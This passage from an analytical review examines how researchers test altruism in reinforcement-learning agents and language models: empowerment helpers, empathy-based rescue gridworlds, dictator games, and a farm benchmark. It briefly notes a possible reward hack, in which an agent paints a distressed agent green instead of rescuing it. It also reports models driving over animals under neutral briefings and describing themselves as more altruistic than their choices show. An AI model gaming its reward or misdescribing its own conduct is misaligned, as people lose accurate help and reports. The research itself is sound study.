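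Their measure, *effective empowerment*, is the influence a person has when she acts as she normally does, whereas Du and colleagues measure the most influence she could have. Effective empowerment is easier to estimate because the helper only has to observe her. But it can't exceed the entropy of her actions, so someone who always takes the left-hand door has no effective empowerment at that point, however many doors are open. People who have made up their minds therefore score low on this measure, as they do on immediate choice.

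*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to language models that help people write code. The assistant learns to complete predictable text and to stop when the text becomes unpredictable. Its training data contain the longest completion whose combined probability, as estimated by a language model, stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5. The first three have a combined probability of about 0.65 and all four about 0.19, so the assistant should write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer. The programmer then doesn't have to write the boilerplate but still makes the design decisions.

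### When more options are not a benefit

Having more options is useful on average. Myers and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that if a person's effective empowerment is high, the average reward she can expect is also high. The proof assumes that she plans far ahead, that she can eventually reach any state, and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states.

People are more likely to have some goals than others, so a robot that helps by opening as many rooms as possible can choose badly. Suppose it can unlock either a corridor with eight empty offices or a single toilet. The corridor would be better for someone equally likely to want any of the nine rooms, but almost any actual visitor would be better off with the toilet. The robot could probably learn this by watching a few visitors.

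Choices that people can't undo are a more serious problem. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then go to far fewer places on holiday. They say that an assistant should not discourage people from having children, but one that only maximised their options would have a reason to. It would also have a reason to discourage them from marrying, taking a vow or finishing a novel. People often want options so that they can choose one and give up the rest, which the hovering copilot prevented.

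Some people also want fewer options. A man who gambles too much may ask a friend to block the betting sites on his phone. A friend who cares about him will do it, but a helper that maximises his choice will unblock them. A helper that planned a year ahead might leave the block in place, because the man is better able to reach his other goals if he can't gamble away his rent. However, the helpers described here plan only a short way ahead, and planning further ahead wouldn't help the couple who want a child.

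*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) is about how giving one person more control can take it away from others. Suppose two people are in separate locked rooms and one has a key that fits both doors. She has more empowerment than the other, even if she never uses the key. If a robot that serves only the second person takes the key and gives it to him, he gains the empowerment she loses. Myers and colleagues recognise that somebody has to decide whom to empower, and that anyone could reverse the sign in the formula to build an "assistant" that makes a political opponent as powerless as possible.

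Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that a helper infers the person's goal when it can and increases the person's control when it can't. This seems sensible, and human helpers do much the same. A host makes tea if she knows her guest wants it, and shows him where everything is if she doesn't know what he wants.

### What helping costs an agent with no stake

Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper is rewarded only for increasing the leader's choice, so when it opens a door for the leader, it loses nothing by its own measure. They can call this altruism because they define altruistic behaviour as intended to benefit others, with a cost to the actor only "sometimes". The behavioural definition requires a cost every time, so whether the helper meets it depends on whether the helper has anything to lose.

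The selfless agents in Sugarscape had something to lose by helping others, because they could starve. The helper in the grid world doesn't eat, tire or die, so it is no worse off however long it stands by a door.

Holding a heavy door drains a physical robot's battery and wears out its motor, but these are not obviously losses to the robot. When a car burns petrol taking someone to hospital, we would say that the driver paid for the trip, not the car. Likewise, the robot's owner pays for the electricity and the repairs, so if anyone has been generous, it is probably the owner. The robots that evolved to share food are different because sharing lowered their own scores, so they had something to lose if such a score counts as a payoff.

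A helper may also give something up by neglecting another task. Suppose a delivery robot gets one point for each parcel. If it stops to free a woman whose path is blocked, and so delivers nine parcels instead of ten, it gives up a point. Du and colleagues' general formula allows for such a trade because it adds the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to a reward for other things, such as avoiding collisions. If the robot loses 1 point for a scrape and the weight is 0.5, it will accept the scrape to give her more than 2 extra bits of empowerment. Franzmeyer and colleagues' helpers had almost no separate reward to lose. The exception was a small penalty in tag for leaving the arena, so a helper that ran outside to protect the leader would have lost some reward of its own.

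On this view, the delivery robot is a behavioural altruist if we treat its points as a payoff. This makes altruism easy to test for, but the test depends on a number that the designer chose and could delete. One may object that the points belong to the robot no more than the battery does, since the company wants the parcels delivered and loses if they are late. If so, it is hard to show that any machine loses anything by helping, unless machines can have a good of their own.

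We could also accept that helping costs such a machine nothing, in which case it isn't a behavioural altruist, however much good it does. It might still be a psychological altruist, which doesn't require a cost, but only if it has motives and they aim at the leader's good. A helper that maximises choice aims at the leader's options rather than the leader's good, and the copilot kept the player's options open by not letting the player land. Russell's machine comes closer, because its objective is what the person actually wants.

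A designer who wanted an altruist in the behavioural sense would have to make the helper lose something by helping. For example, she could subtract half a point whenever it opened a door and give it one point for each extra bit of choice. The helper would then make a small sacrifice to open a door that added a whole bit, but would leave shut any door that added only 0.4 of a bit. Someone waiting behind the second door would be better off with the original helper, which opens both doors and gives up nothing.

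## Rescue and help as tests of ethical behaviour in machines

An agent with no task of its own can help without giving anything up. Some researchers have therefore given an agent a job, put somebody in trouble nearby, and called the agent ethical if it leaves the job to help. We can then measure how much time or how many points the agent loses by helping. Whether the help is altruistic may also depend on why the agent gave it. For example, a robot that frees a man only because he is blocking its way would have left him there if he had not been in its way.

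### A robot that keeps another from harm

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an early example. According to *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), the system gave a wheeled robot a version of Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A second robot stood in for the human, and the first could step in to stop it from harming itself.

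Bussmann and colleagues compare the system to model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses a model of its surroundings to predict the result of each action. The robot helps because it follows a rule about which results to avoid, so it needs no concern for the other robot and no reward for saving it. Asimov's law also doesn't take into account what the robot loses by helping, so the robot should step in however far it has to go. Success is easy to score because the other robot either comes to harm or doesn't.

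The law is less useful if two others are heading for danger and the robot can reach only one. Whichever it saves, it lets the other come to harm, so every choice breaks the law. Someone has to add a rule for choosing, such as saving the nearer one, but even that may fail. If the robot decides again at every moment and which one is nearer keeps changing, it may turn back and forth until it is too late to save either.

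### Changing places with a cat

Bussmann and colleagues wanted a robot to avoid harming others without anyone listing the harms in advance. Their agent uses Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the agent estimates Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in state s. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) is a neural network that makes these estimates.

Their version, Empathic DQN, has a second network that also considers the other agent. At each step, the program constructs an imaginary state in which the two have swapped places, and uses the first network to estimate how good that state would be for the learning agent. It then trains the second network towards

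β·y + (1 − β)·γ·max Q(s′, a)

where y is the value of the agent's own position, s′ is the imaginary state, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The number β is the agent's selfishness. At 1 the agent is an ordinary DQN, and at 0 it is a selfless agent that pursues only what it takes to be the other's reward.

One experiment put a robot in a room with a cat that wandered at random. The robot earned one point for every step it stayed in working order, up to 500 steps. When the two collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. A harmed cat left the room, and the cat was the only danger there, so a selfish robot had a reason to run it over. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They learned more slowly and survived for less time, but eventually learned to survive without harming it. An ordinary DQN with a penalty of 100 points for harming the cat also harmed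 it less, so the main advantage of swapping places is that nobody has to think of the penalty.

In the other experiment, a robot and a human shared a room with nine batteries. Each one's first battery was worth 1 point, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. If the robot had four and the human had none, the next battery was worth 0.6 to the robot and 1 to the human. Bussmann and colleagues scored the result by equality, which is twice the smaller point total divided by the sum of both. It is 1 if the two do equally well and 0 if one gets nothing. Robots with a selfishness of 0.5 scored highest. At 0.25 the robot scored lower because it left itself with fewer batteries than the human, although a count of helpful acts would have ranked this more generous robot first.

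The robot in these experiments helps only by doing no harm or by leaving things for others, so neither experiment involves a rescue. The method also assumes that the same things are rewarding for others as for the robot. As Bussmann and colleagues point out, a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would not. They also programmed the swap by hand, and it worked even when the cat was out of the robot's sight.

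*EMOTE* (2023) describes an agent that learns to translate another agent's situation into an equivalent one of its own. In one test, where each agent had its own food pellets, the learning agent came to treat the other's pellets much like its own. It mostly translated its own pellet, which the other agent ignored, into bare floor. In another test, it sometimes translated a button in front of a door into a pellet. The other agent approached the door much as the learning agent approached its food.

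### Sharing another's pain

In *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022) based a test on an experiment in which rats learned to open a door for a trapped companion. Their agent first had to learn what they call pain. When it hit a dangerous object, its controls went wrong, so a command to go right sent it left. The agent kept predicting its next position, and the program treated a wrong prediction as a sign of damage, which put the agent into its pain state and turned it red. "Pain" is a label for this state, and the experiment does not require the agent to feel anything.

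The agent could also see its own colour. Its spiking neural network, whose units send brief pulses, strengthened the connections between units that fired one after another. After 100 rounds, seeing red activated the agent's pain units even when it was another agent that was red. A separate group of units fired only when the agent itself was in pain, which kept it from turning red in response to another agent's pain.

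In the rescue test, agent A was safe behind a wall while agent B explored the dangerous side. When B hit the object and turned red, A's pain units fired. A switch on A's side opened a passage through which B could escape and recover, which also ended A's pain. The program treated this relief as a reward, so A learned to go to the switch as quickly as it could. The rescue succeeded if B got out. Feng and colleagues describe no competing task for A and no penalty for moving to the switch, so the test shows that A can help B but not that it will give anything up to do so.

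Feng and colleagues write that A indirectly helps itself by helping B. This is very close to the egoistic explanation that Batson tested by letting students leave instead of watching Elaine receive shocks. A cannot leave. If turning its back on B ended its pain just as well as using the switch, A would do whichever took less time. Adding a door on A's side of the wall would be an easy way to test this.

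### Leaving a task to help

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Affective Empathy Mechanisms*, gave A something to lose. Each step costs A 1 point, and reaching its own goal earns 10. If it goes to a different square, B's colour changes from red to green, which relieves the distress A has picked up from B. A's total reward is

R = R_task + D

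where D is a signal modelled on dopamine, a chemical that the brain uses in learning from rewards. It equals 30 times the difference between how fast the model's dopamine units fire and how fast the program predicted they would. Suppose the program predicts 0 and the actual rate is 0.4. D is then 12. The prediction then moves a fifth of the way to the actual rate, so if the rate stays at 0.4, D is 9.6 on the next step. Distress holds the dopamine units down, so relieving it raises D.

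Zhao and colleagues varied how strongly A's distress units responded to B, and called this the level of empathy. At 95%, A helped in all ten episodes once training had settled. At 70% it helped in five to nine of the ten, at 45% in three to six, and at 10% in none. In one run without empathy, A went straight to its own goal four squares away, although the place where it could help was only two squares away.

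The paper notes that people with more empathy also show stronger altruistic preferences, and presents the match as support for its model. This support is weak, because raising the model's empathy level increases its reward for helping, so more helping is expected by design. The threshold for helping is more informative. A began to help when D made up more than 47.3% of the sum of D and the task reward. If the task reward is 10, relieving B's distress has to be worth about 9 before A helps.

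The November 2025 revision of the paper adds a test in which B feigns distress with a probability of 50% and keeps wandering back into trouble after A rescues it. Zhao and colleagues ran ten trials of up to 100 steps. The table gives A's average score and the total numbers of rescues and goals over all ten trials.

| Condition | Average score | Useful rescues | Needless rescues | Times A reached its own goal |
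|---|---|---|---|---|
| B pretends, A has no defence | −60.9 | 124 | 63 | 4 |
| B pretends, A checks B's surroundings | −10.8 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| B never pretends | −12 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With the defence, A considers whether B is somewhere that would have distressed A. This stopped all the needless rescues, though Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the deception was crude and easy to detect. The table also shows that a count of rescues can be misleading. The agent without the defence made ten times as many useful rescues as the agent with it, largely because a trial ended when A reached its goal, and the agent without the defence seldom reached it.

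Another test had three agents and ten snowdrifts. Whenever an agent cleared a drift, all three gained 6 points and the agent that cleared it lost 4. Agents with full empathy cleared 8.53 drifts on average, and those with none cleared 0.293. Whether clearing a drift is altruistic depends on the comparison, because the agent ends up 4 points worse off than if another agent had cleared it, but 2 points better off than if nobody had.

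Selfish agents should therefore clear some snow, so the agents with no empathy did poorly even at serving their own interests. An ordinary DQN, which also has no empathy, cleared 4.28 drifts. Using that as the selfish benchmark removes about half of the gap between no empathy and full empathy. The full-empathy agents still beat the other methods in the comparison, including Empathic DQN (4.59 drifts) and agents that shared their rewards (6.71).

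### The child in the vat

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang saves a child who has fallen into a large water vat while playing, by smashing the vat. In the paper's version, an agent crosses a seven-by-five grid to reach a goal. It gets 1.00 for arriving and −0.01 for every step. A ten-step detour therefore lowers its total reward by 0.10, plus a little more because later rewards count for less.

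The agent can move in four directions, wait, or smash. Smashing breaks every adjacent vat, up to four at once. If the agent walks into an intact vat, it stays stuck until the episode ends, so it can learn from experience what being in a vat is like. It neither gains points for freeing people nor loses them for breaking vats. Tong and colleagues want the agent to rescue people anyway, and otherwise to leave the vats alone.

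To achieve this, the program makes up 30 imaginary reward functions, each of which assigns random numbers between 0 and 1 to the things the agent could do in each state. The agent never pursues these rewards. It uses what it learns from moving around the real grid to estimate how well it could do if each were its aim. After an action a takes it from state s to state s′, it updates each estimate by

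Qᵢ(s, a) ← max[Qᵢ(s, a), Rᵢ(s, a) + γ·max Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

where Rᵢ is the imaginary reward and γ is 0.99. The estimate keeps the best result found so far, so it can rise but never fall.

The program then compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅. The penalty for side effects is

R_nse = (1/N) Σ |min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅))|

where N is the number of imaginary rewards. Suppose there were only three, and smashing a vat changed their values by −0.3, +0.2 and −0.1. The formula ignores the gain, so the penalty is (0.3 + 0 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.13. A broken vat stays broken, which rules out some futures and so lowers the estimates for aims that needed them.

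The program compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing *at this step*. Using the start of the episode as the baseline would penalise the agent for changes it had not caused. The program could also penalise the agent repeatedly for the same broken vat if the baseline were a world in which the agent had never acted.

The empathy term makes the same comparison from the other person's position, s_o:

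R_emp = (1/N) Σ [Qᵢ(s_o, a) − Qᵢ(s_o, ∅)]

Here gains count as well as losses. If the three values changed by +0.6, −0.1 and +0.4, the term would be 0.3. The term favours rescue because a free person can pursue more aims than a trapped one. Suppose an imaginary reward depended only on where a person stood. Someone stuck in a vat would get the value of that one square, 0.5 on average, while someone free to walk to the best of nine squares would get 0.9 on average. So the agent is responding to the other person's options, much like the helpers that open doors for a leader whose goal they don't know.

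The total reward is

R_total = (R_env − αR_nse + βR_emp) / ((α + β)/2)

where R_env is the reward for the task, and α and β are weights. If both weights are 10, this reduces to R_env/10 − R_nse + R_emp, so reaching the goal adds only 0.1. Raising both weights has the same effect on the agent's choices as making it care less about its own task.

Tong and colleagues trained agents with different parts of this formula in several layouts. The table shows how often the agents rescued the trapped person in the last 100 training episodes.

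| Layout | Task only | Task and side-effect penalty | Task and empathy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vat on the agent's shortest path | 0.987 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Vat off to the side | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Several vats in a C shape | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Rescue from the nearest side also breaks an empty vat | 0.035 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

In the top row, an agent rewarded only for its own task rescues the person 98.7% of the time. It smashes the vat because the vat is in its way and would do the same if the vat were empty, so the rescue is a by-product. An agent with the full reward rescues him 99.8% of the time, but we can't tell from its success rate whether it did so for his sake. When the vat is off to the side, smashing it brings the agent no closer to the goal, and the purely task-driven agent never does it. The agent with the full reward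 still smashes it in 99.8% of episodes, giving up some of its task reward each time, which is good evidence that the person's situation affects its choice.

Comparing the second and fourth columns of the top row provides some evidence of this kind. The side-effect penalty gives the agent a reason to walk round the vat, and the rescue rate falls to 0.3%. Adding the empathy term raises it to 99.8%. The agent in the last column therefore smashes the vat despite having a reason not to, which the agent in the first column lacked.

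The penalty made the most difference when nobody needed help. In a layout with an empty vat on the shortest path, 99.2% of vats survived when the reward included the penalty, compared with 0.7% when it had only the task and empathy terms. The penalty made hardly any difference where somebody was trapped. In the layout where a careless rescue breaks an extra vat, 51.9% of vats survived with the penalty and 56.1% without it. Tong and colleagues suggest that sparing vats may also serve other people's interests, so the empathy term already discourages needless smashing.

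Empathic DQN, also tested on the grid, often rescued people close to its shortest path but did poorly when rescue required a detour. It evaluates the trapped person's situation by the agent's own task, which may have little to do with the person's.

### Raising the price of help

A single detour shows that an agent will accept some cost to help, but not how much. In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) propose repeatedly raising the cost to see whether the agent keeps helping. They compare two people who volunteer for a charity. If one stops as soon as the person he wanted to impress leaves, and the other continues, the second seems to have the better motive.

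The second volunteer may, however, persist at any task, whether or not it helps anyone. Mao and colleagues therefore set two conditions for calling one agent's behaviour more moral than another's. The more moral agent's help should be less sensitive to rising costs, and that agent should still respond sensibly to costs when nothing moral is at stake. A woman who will walk five miles to visit a sick neighbour, but not to save ten cents on milk, meets both conditions.

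Mao and colleagues' test has two fruit pickers, one tall and one short. The tall picker can reach fruit on trees and shrubs and can eat any of it, but all fruit looks red to it. The short picker can digest only yellow fruit and can reach only shrubs, where its attempts to pick succeed 30% of the time. It can tell yellow from red but can't tell a tree from a shrub. It therefore has to show the tall picker which fruit it wants by trying and failing to pick it. They count one act of helping when the short picker tries and fails to get a yellow fruit, the tall one picks that fruit and drops it, and the short one picks it up and eats it.

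A desert between the red fruit and the yellow made helping a greater sacrifice for the tall picker, which could live on red fruit alone and couldn't eat while crossing. During training, the desert's width was either 0 or an odd number of squares up to 15. In the test, the widths were even numbers from 0 to 20, so the pickers had to adapt to deserts wider than any they had trained on.

The tall picker helps because Mao and colleagues changed its reward to

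r′ = r_tall − β·max(r̃_tall − r̃_short, 0)

where r is the reward for eating, r̃ is a running total of past rewards that fades by 2.5% at each step, and β is how much the picker dislikes being ahead. They trained tall pickers A, B and C with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. All of them helped less as the desert widened, but A kept helping more than B, and C stopped altogether once the cost rose.

Mao and colleagues draw no conclusion about which picker is more moral, because they did not test any morally neutral behaviour. They suspect that their pickers would act much the same if the short one weren't there, which would show that A had learned an inflexible habit of carrying fruit around.

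The rescue test with the dopamine signal was a similar trial, because Zhao and colleagues recorded how far agent A was from the place where it could help. With empathy at 80% or more, A helped at any distance. With a middling level of empathy, it helped much less when it was far away, and with very little empathy, it helped only occasionally, when it was close. The agents with the most empathy did best on the first of Mao and colleagues' conditions, but again there was no neutral task for comparison.

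Ignoring cost is also an odd thing to admire. The selfless agent in Sugarscape that starves to spare its neighbour a tenth of a unit would score highest for persistence. Someone who cares about the short picker has good reason to cross a wide desert if the picker is starving, but little reason to cross it for the picker's twentieth fruit of the day. A better test would vary the benefit as well as the cost. If an agent is responding to the other's need rather than acting from habit, it should help more when the need is greater.

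### Who chose the right answer

In nearly all these experiments, the designers decided in advance that helping was right. The vat test is better than most, because in two of its six layouts nobody is trapped and the agent should leave every vat alone, so an agent that always smashed the vats would fail. But whenever someone is in a vat, the right answer is to free them, and doing so wrongs nobody.

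Harder cases would be easy to add. A man might be hiding in the vat during a game and want to stay there. The empathy term would still count his freedom as a gain, because it measures what he could do, not what he wants. In another case, two people might be trapped with time to free only one, and the agent might already have promised to help the one farther away.

The test with a deceptive B partly addresses this, because A sometimes ought to refuse. But A refuses only when B doesn't need help, so A never has to turn down someone in real trouble for the sake of someone else.

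The designers' ethical theories also have surprisingly little to do with how the agents work. In the abstract of their first version, Zhao and colleagues say they based the reward on utilitarianism. In the revised version, they say they based it on deontology, with the principle of never remaining indifferent to others in distress. Yet the revised reward still adds points for the task to points for relief, and agents with moderate empathy still decline to help when the walk is too long. Most deontologists do not think a duty gives way whenever fulfilling it would lose too many points.

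Tong and colleagues can more plausibly claim to have left the answer open, since none of their imaginary rewards mentions vats or people. But they concede that their agent does not need to understand morality. They also chose a formula that rewards the agent for other people's options, and built a world in which that reward leads to rescue.

### Weights and small worlds

Someone also has to choose how much weight an agent gives to others compared with its own task. Tong and colleagues tested weights between 1 and 20 and found that most made little difference, except that at 1 the agents broke empty vats to take a shortcut. The result therefore doesn't depend on one lucky setting, but the tests don't show what the weights should be in a world where a detour takes someone an hour and a broken vat costs a month's wages.

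Mao and colleagues instead vary the weight and ask whether an observer could detect the change from behaviour alone. This seems the most defensible use of such agents, because we know the weight we gave them and can check whether a test detects it. If a test can't distinguish a picker with a weight of 0.75 from one with 0.25, we shouldn't trust it to identify the aims of an agent we didn't design.

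The worlds are tiny. The vat grid has 35 squares, the agent sees all of them, and the trapped person never moves. Zhao and colleagues restricted what their agents could see in the snowdrift game. Agents with full empathy still cleared 8.2 drifts with a five-by-five view, but only 6.8 with a three-by-three view. Agents with 50% empathy cleared 6.0 with the five-by-five view, up from 4.6 with a full view. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent that can't see the others is less inclined to wait for them to do the work.

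They also used two small humanoid robots. One robot learned to associate having its own arm bent with pain, and called out "Stop it!" when a person bent the other robot's arm. The program gave it the other robot's joint signals directly, so it did not have to recognise the injury by sight. It also gave up nothing by calling out, so this demonstrates the empathy network but does not test altruism.

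### Helping at a profit

Adding a reward for empathy may leave the agent better off for helping, in which case it seems to give up nothing. For example, if the agent in Zhao and colleagues' test takes six extra steps to relieve B, it loses 6 points. If the relief earns it 9 points, it ends up 3 points ahead.

The picker's dislike of being ahead can further increase its reward for helping. If a fruit is worth 1 point, eating it raises the running total by 1 at first, then by 0.975, and so on, which adds up to 40. While picker A is ahead, each fruit it eats earns it 1 point but can lead to as much as 30 points in later penalties. Even for picker C, those penalties can reach 10 points. They shrink if the picker discounts the future, but they still give it a strong reason to feed the short picker so that it can eat with less penalty. It could also avoid the penalties by eating less and helping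 nobody, because the formula penalises inequality and doesn't directly reward the short picker's good.

Any help that an agent learns to give will be profitable in this sense, so we have to measure its cost in payoff instead. The agent that takes six extra steps for B loses 6 points, and the one that goes round to the vat loses a few hundredths of a point. Both are behavioural altruists if we accept task points as a payoff. An agent that clears a snowdrift nobody else would have cleared is not a behavioural altruist, because it gains 2 points.

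In Feng and colleagues' experiment and Zhao and colleagues' rescue test, the added reward comes from A's relief, which depends on B's colour. If A could paint B green and leave it in danger, it would get the same relief as from a rescue, and without the defence against deception it would have no reason to do more. Painting the other person would not increase the vat agent's reward, which depends on where that person can go.

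Looking inside a network might also help test for ethical behaviour. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) trained small neural networks on a cooperative game called Frog and Toad to see whether they would develop shared patterns for self and other without anyone building these in. Networks of a suitable size did, and Wyrick reports that the patterns supported cooperative behaviour. However, the networks learned by supervised learning, from examples labelled with the right answers, so the designer still had to decide when the frog should help the toad, even without having to add a reward for empathy.

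## Altruistic choices by language models

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to be a useful assistant. Although language models were not designed to be altruists, they will divide ten dollars with a stranger if asked. Researchers have therefore begun to apply the definition of altruism as a costly act that benefits others to the models' answers.

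### Does the model want the money?

A language model that gives away three of its ten dollars in the dictator game may not value any of the money, whereas a student presumably would. In an early experiment, published in 2023, Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich tested whether several of OpenAI's language models valued their own payoffs. Before a model could share anything, they asked it to choose its own payoff from a range of amounts, with nobody else involved. The payoffs were tokens, the units in which OpenAI charges for its models' services. Only the most advanced model chose the maximum in most trials, doing so 92% of the time.

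That model was also the most generous in the dictator game. It gave other AI agents about as much as people give one another, but gave much less to the experimenter or an anonymous charity.

The gifts would be hard to interpret without the solo test. A model that picks a number from 0 to 10 at random gives away five on average, which looks generous but involves no sacrifice. But passing the test doesn't show that a model wants tokens. It may take the largest amount because people usually answer such questions that way in its training text. In 2023 Johnson and Obradovich wrote of behaviour consistent with altruism in an AI agent, but they gave the 2025 journal version a more cautious title, *Testing for completions that simulate altruism in early language models*.

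### Mostly equal splits

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) ran the dictator game without a solo test on eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They worded the instructions in ten neutral ways and ran each version ten times. Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. Grok 3 mini, Gemini and Llama 3 often gave away more than half, and Qwen 2.5 was more inclined than the others to favour itself.

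Some of these gifts depended on details that should not matter. Gemini gave away far more when the currency was written as "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people tend to become less generous. Several models gave more when the question followed a long set of general instructions, such as the one DeepSeek uses for its chatbot.

An equal split could reflect a rule about fairness instead of concern for the recipient. Telling a model to be selfless can help distinguish the two, since a selfless agent gives everything away. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) describes ultimatum games in which some proposers had this instruction and were supposed to keep no more than 30%. In a later check, newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, did not consistently stay within that limit. The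 check used only ten games per condition, but it suggests that even current models can be poor at playing an altruist.

### Does reasoning make models less generous?

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four such models with versions that answer directly, using 100 dictator games for each. The table shows the average share each model gave away.

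| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6% | 42.0% |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 47.3% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 48.8% | 27.6% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 41.0% | 32.1% |

The reasoning models gave less in every case, but three of the four gave roughly what people give, so "greed" is a strong word for their behavior.

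Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o play a single round of a game in which four players can each contribute to a pot. The pot doubles and the players share it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of what she puts in. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly but in only 33% when it first worked through fifteen steps. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Such a step can be expected to reduce contributions, which weakens the second experiment but not the comparison in the table.

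Reasoning had the opposite effect in a newer test, *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), which put language models in charge of two tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocked the route, the tractor stopped and the model chose whether to drive over it, which used no fuel, or go round it, which usually used two units. One briefing said that the team would be scored on its harvest and its teamwork. Another added "your morality" without defining it. Neither mentioned animals. The table shows how often two models drove over the animal.

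| Model | Briefing | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mentions morality | 4.5% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Neutral | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | Mentions morality | 5.4% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | Neutral | 91.0% | 98.3% |

When Haiku used reasoning, it saved most of the animals if the briefing mentioned morality and very few otherwise. With the moral briefing, it reasoned that a moral agent would avoid killing a pig, but with the neutral one, it reasoned that the pig was "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free".

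Both results make sense if reasoning mainly helps a model work out what counts as success under the instructions. In a game described in terms of points, success probably means the model's own points, and in a farm scenario that scores morality, it includes sparing pigs. If this guess is right, adding the line about morality to the dictator game should make reasoning models give more, perhaps more than models that answer directly.

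### Changing what happens inside a model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal causes of giving in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model that anyone can download. With a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4% of its money on average. Calling it "a generous decision maker" in the prompt raised this only to 49.1%, while replacing "generous" with "selfish" lowered it to 22.1%.

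The two prompts differ in one word, so any difference in the model's internal activity must come from that word. Zhang and colleagues recorded this activity as a long list of numbers, h, at each layer of the network and calculated

δ = h(generous) − h(selfish)

They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the activity into a limited number of active features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Each feature has a direction, d, and its score is δ·d, which is large if the difference between the prompts lies mostly along that direction. To exclude features that merely respond to one phrasing, they repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts, which used different sums of money or words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept features that scored highly, and with the same sign, in all nine pairs. The top 2,048 made up 0.024% of all features.

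The researchers tested whether these features affect giving by running the generous prompt with some features' values replaced by those from the selfish prompt. Changing the 328 features most associated with tasks that need several steps of reasoning lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Changing 327 features associated with quicker judgements lowered it by only 1.0 point, and changing a random set of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6 points.

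They also combined the differences into a single vector, f, and added it to the model's activity under the neutral prompt:

h′ = h + αf

A positive α moved the model towards an equal split and a negative α towards giving nothing. The same vector worked in other games. In the trust game, where a player decides how much to invest with a partner who may return some of the proceeds, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money, but 43.2% when α was 1 and 2.8% when α was −1. The vector hardly changed its answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it was not simply making the model choose larger numbers.

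These experiments show that generosity in different games has some common causes inside the model, which is evidence against each answer being a separate memorised response. They don't show that the cause is concern for the other player. The features came from comparing "generous" with "selfish", so they may represent the character the model is playing. In the ultimatum game, the generous setting also raised the lowest offer the model would accept. Refusing an offer leaves the proposer with nothing, so someone who cared only about the proposer would accept any offer. Refusing low offers fits a rule about fairness better.

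### What models claim and what they choose

People often describe themselves as kinder than they are. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) used three measures to test whether 24 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, do the same.

The first is based on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to detect attitudes from how quickly people sort words. Reaction times mean little for language models, so Andric instead counted how they sorted words such as "generous" and "greedy" into "other-interest" and "self-interest". The score is

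P(positive word → other) + P(negative word → self) − 1

and runs from −1 to 1. The average was 0.87. This is close to a vocabulary test, since a model could hardly put "selfless" under self-interest without misunderstanding the word.

For the second measure, the models rated 15 statements about their own altruism from 1 to 7. The average was 5.65, which Andric converted to 77.5% by subtracting 1 and dividing by 6. For the third, they made choices in 17 situations, each presented three times, with no middle option. In one, a friend has a free Saturday and can either relax or help a neighbour move. The models chose the option that favoured others 65.6% of the time, ranging from 47.9% for Mistral Nemo to 85.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

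The gap between self-description and choice was 11.9 percentage points, and 18 of the 24 models rated their own altruism more than five points above what their choices showed. None of the measures clearly predicted another. Choices had a correlation of 0.22 with the word test and 0.36 with self-description, and neither was statistically significant. With only 24 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation with self-description runs from −0.04 to 0.66.

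The 11.9 points are a doubtful measure of overconfidence, because the two percentages are on different scales. A model that rates itself 5 out of 7 for helpfulness scores 67%, but it hasn't predicted that it will help in 67% of these cases. Some of the choices are also extreme, such as donating all of $100 or keeping all of it. A model could advise a friend to keep some money for rent without contradicting its description of itself as altruistic.

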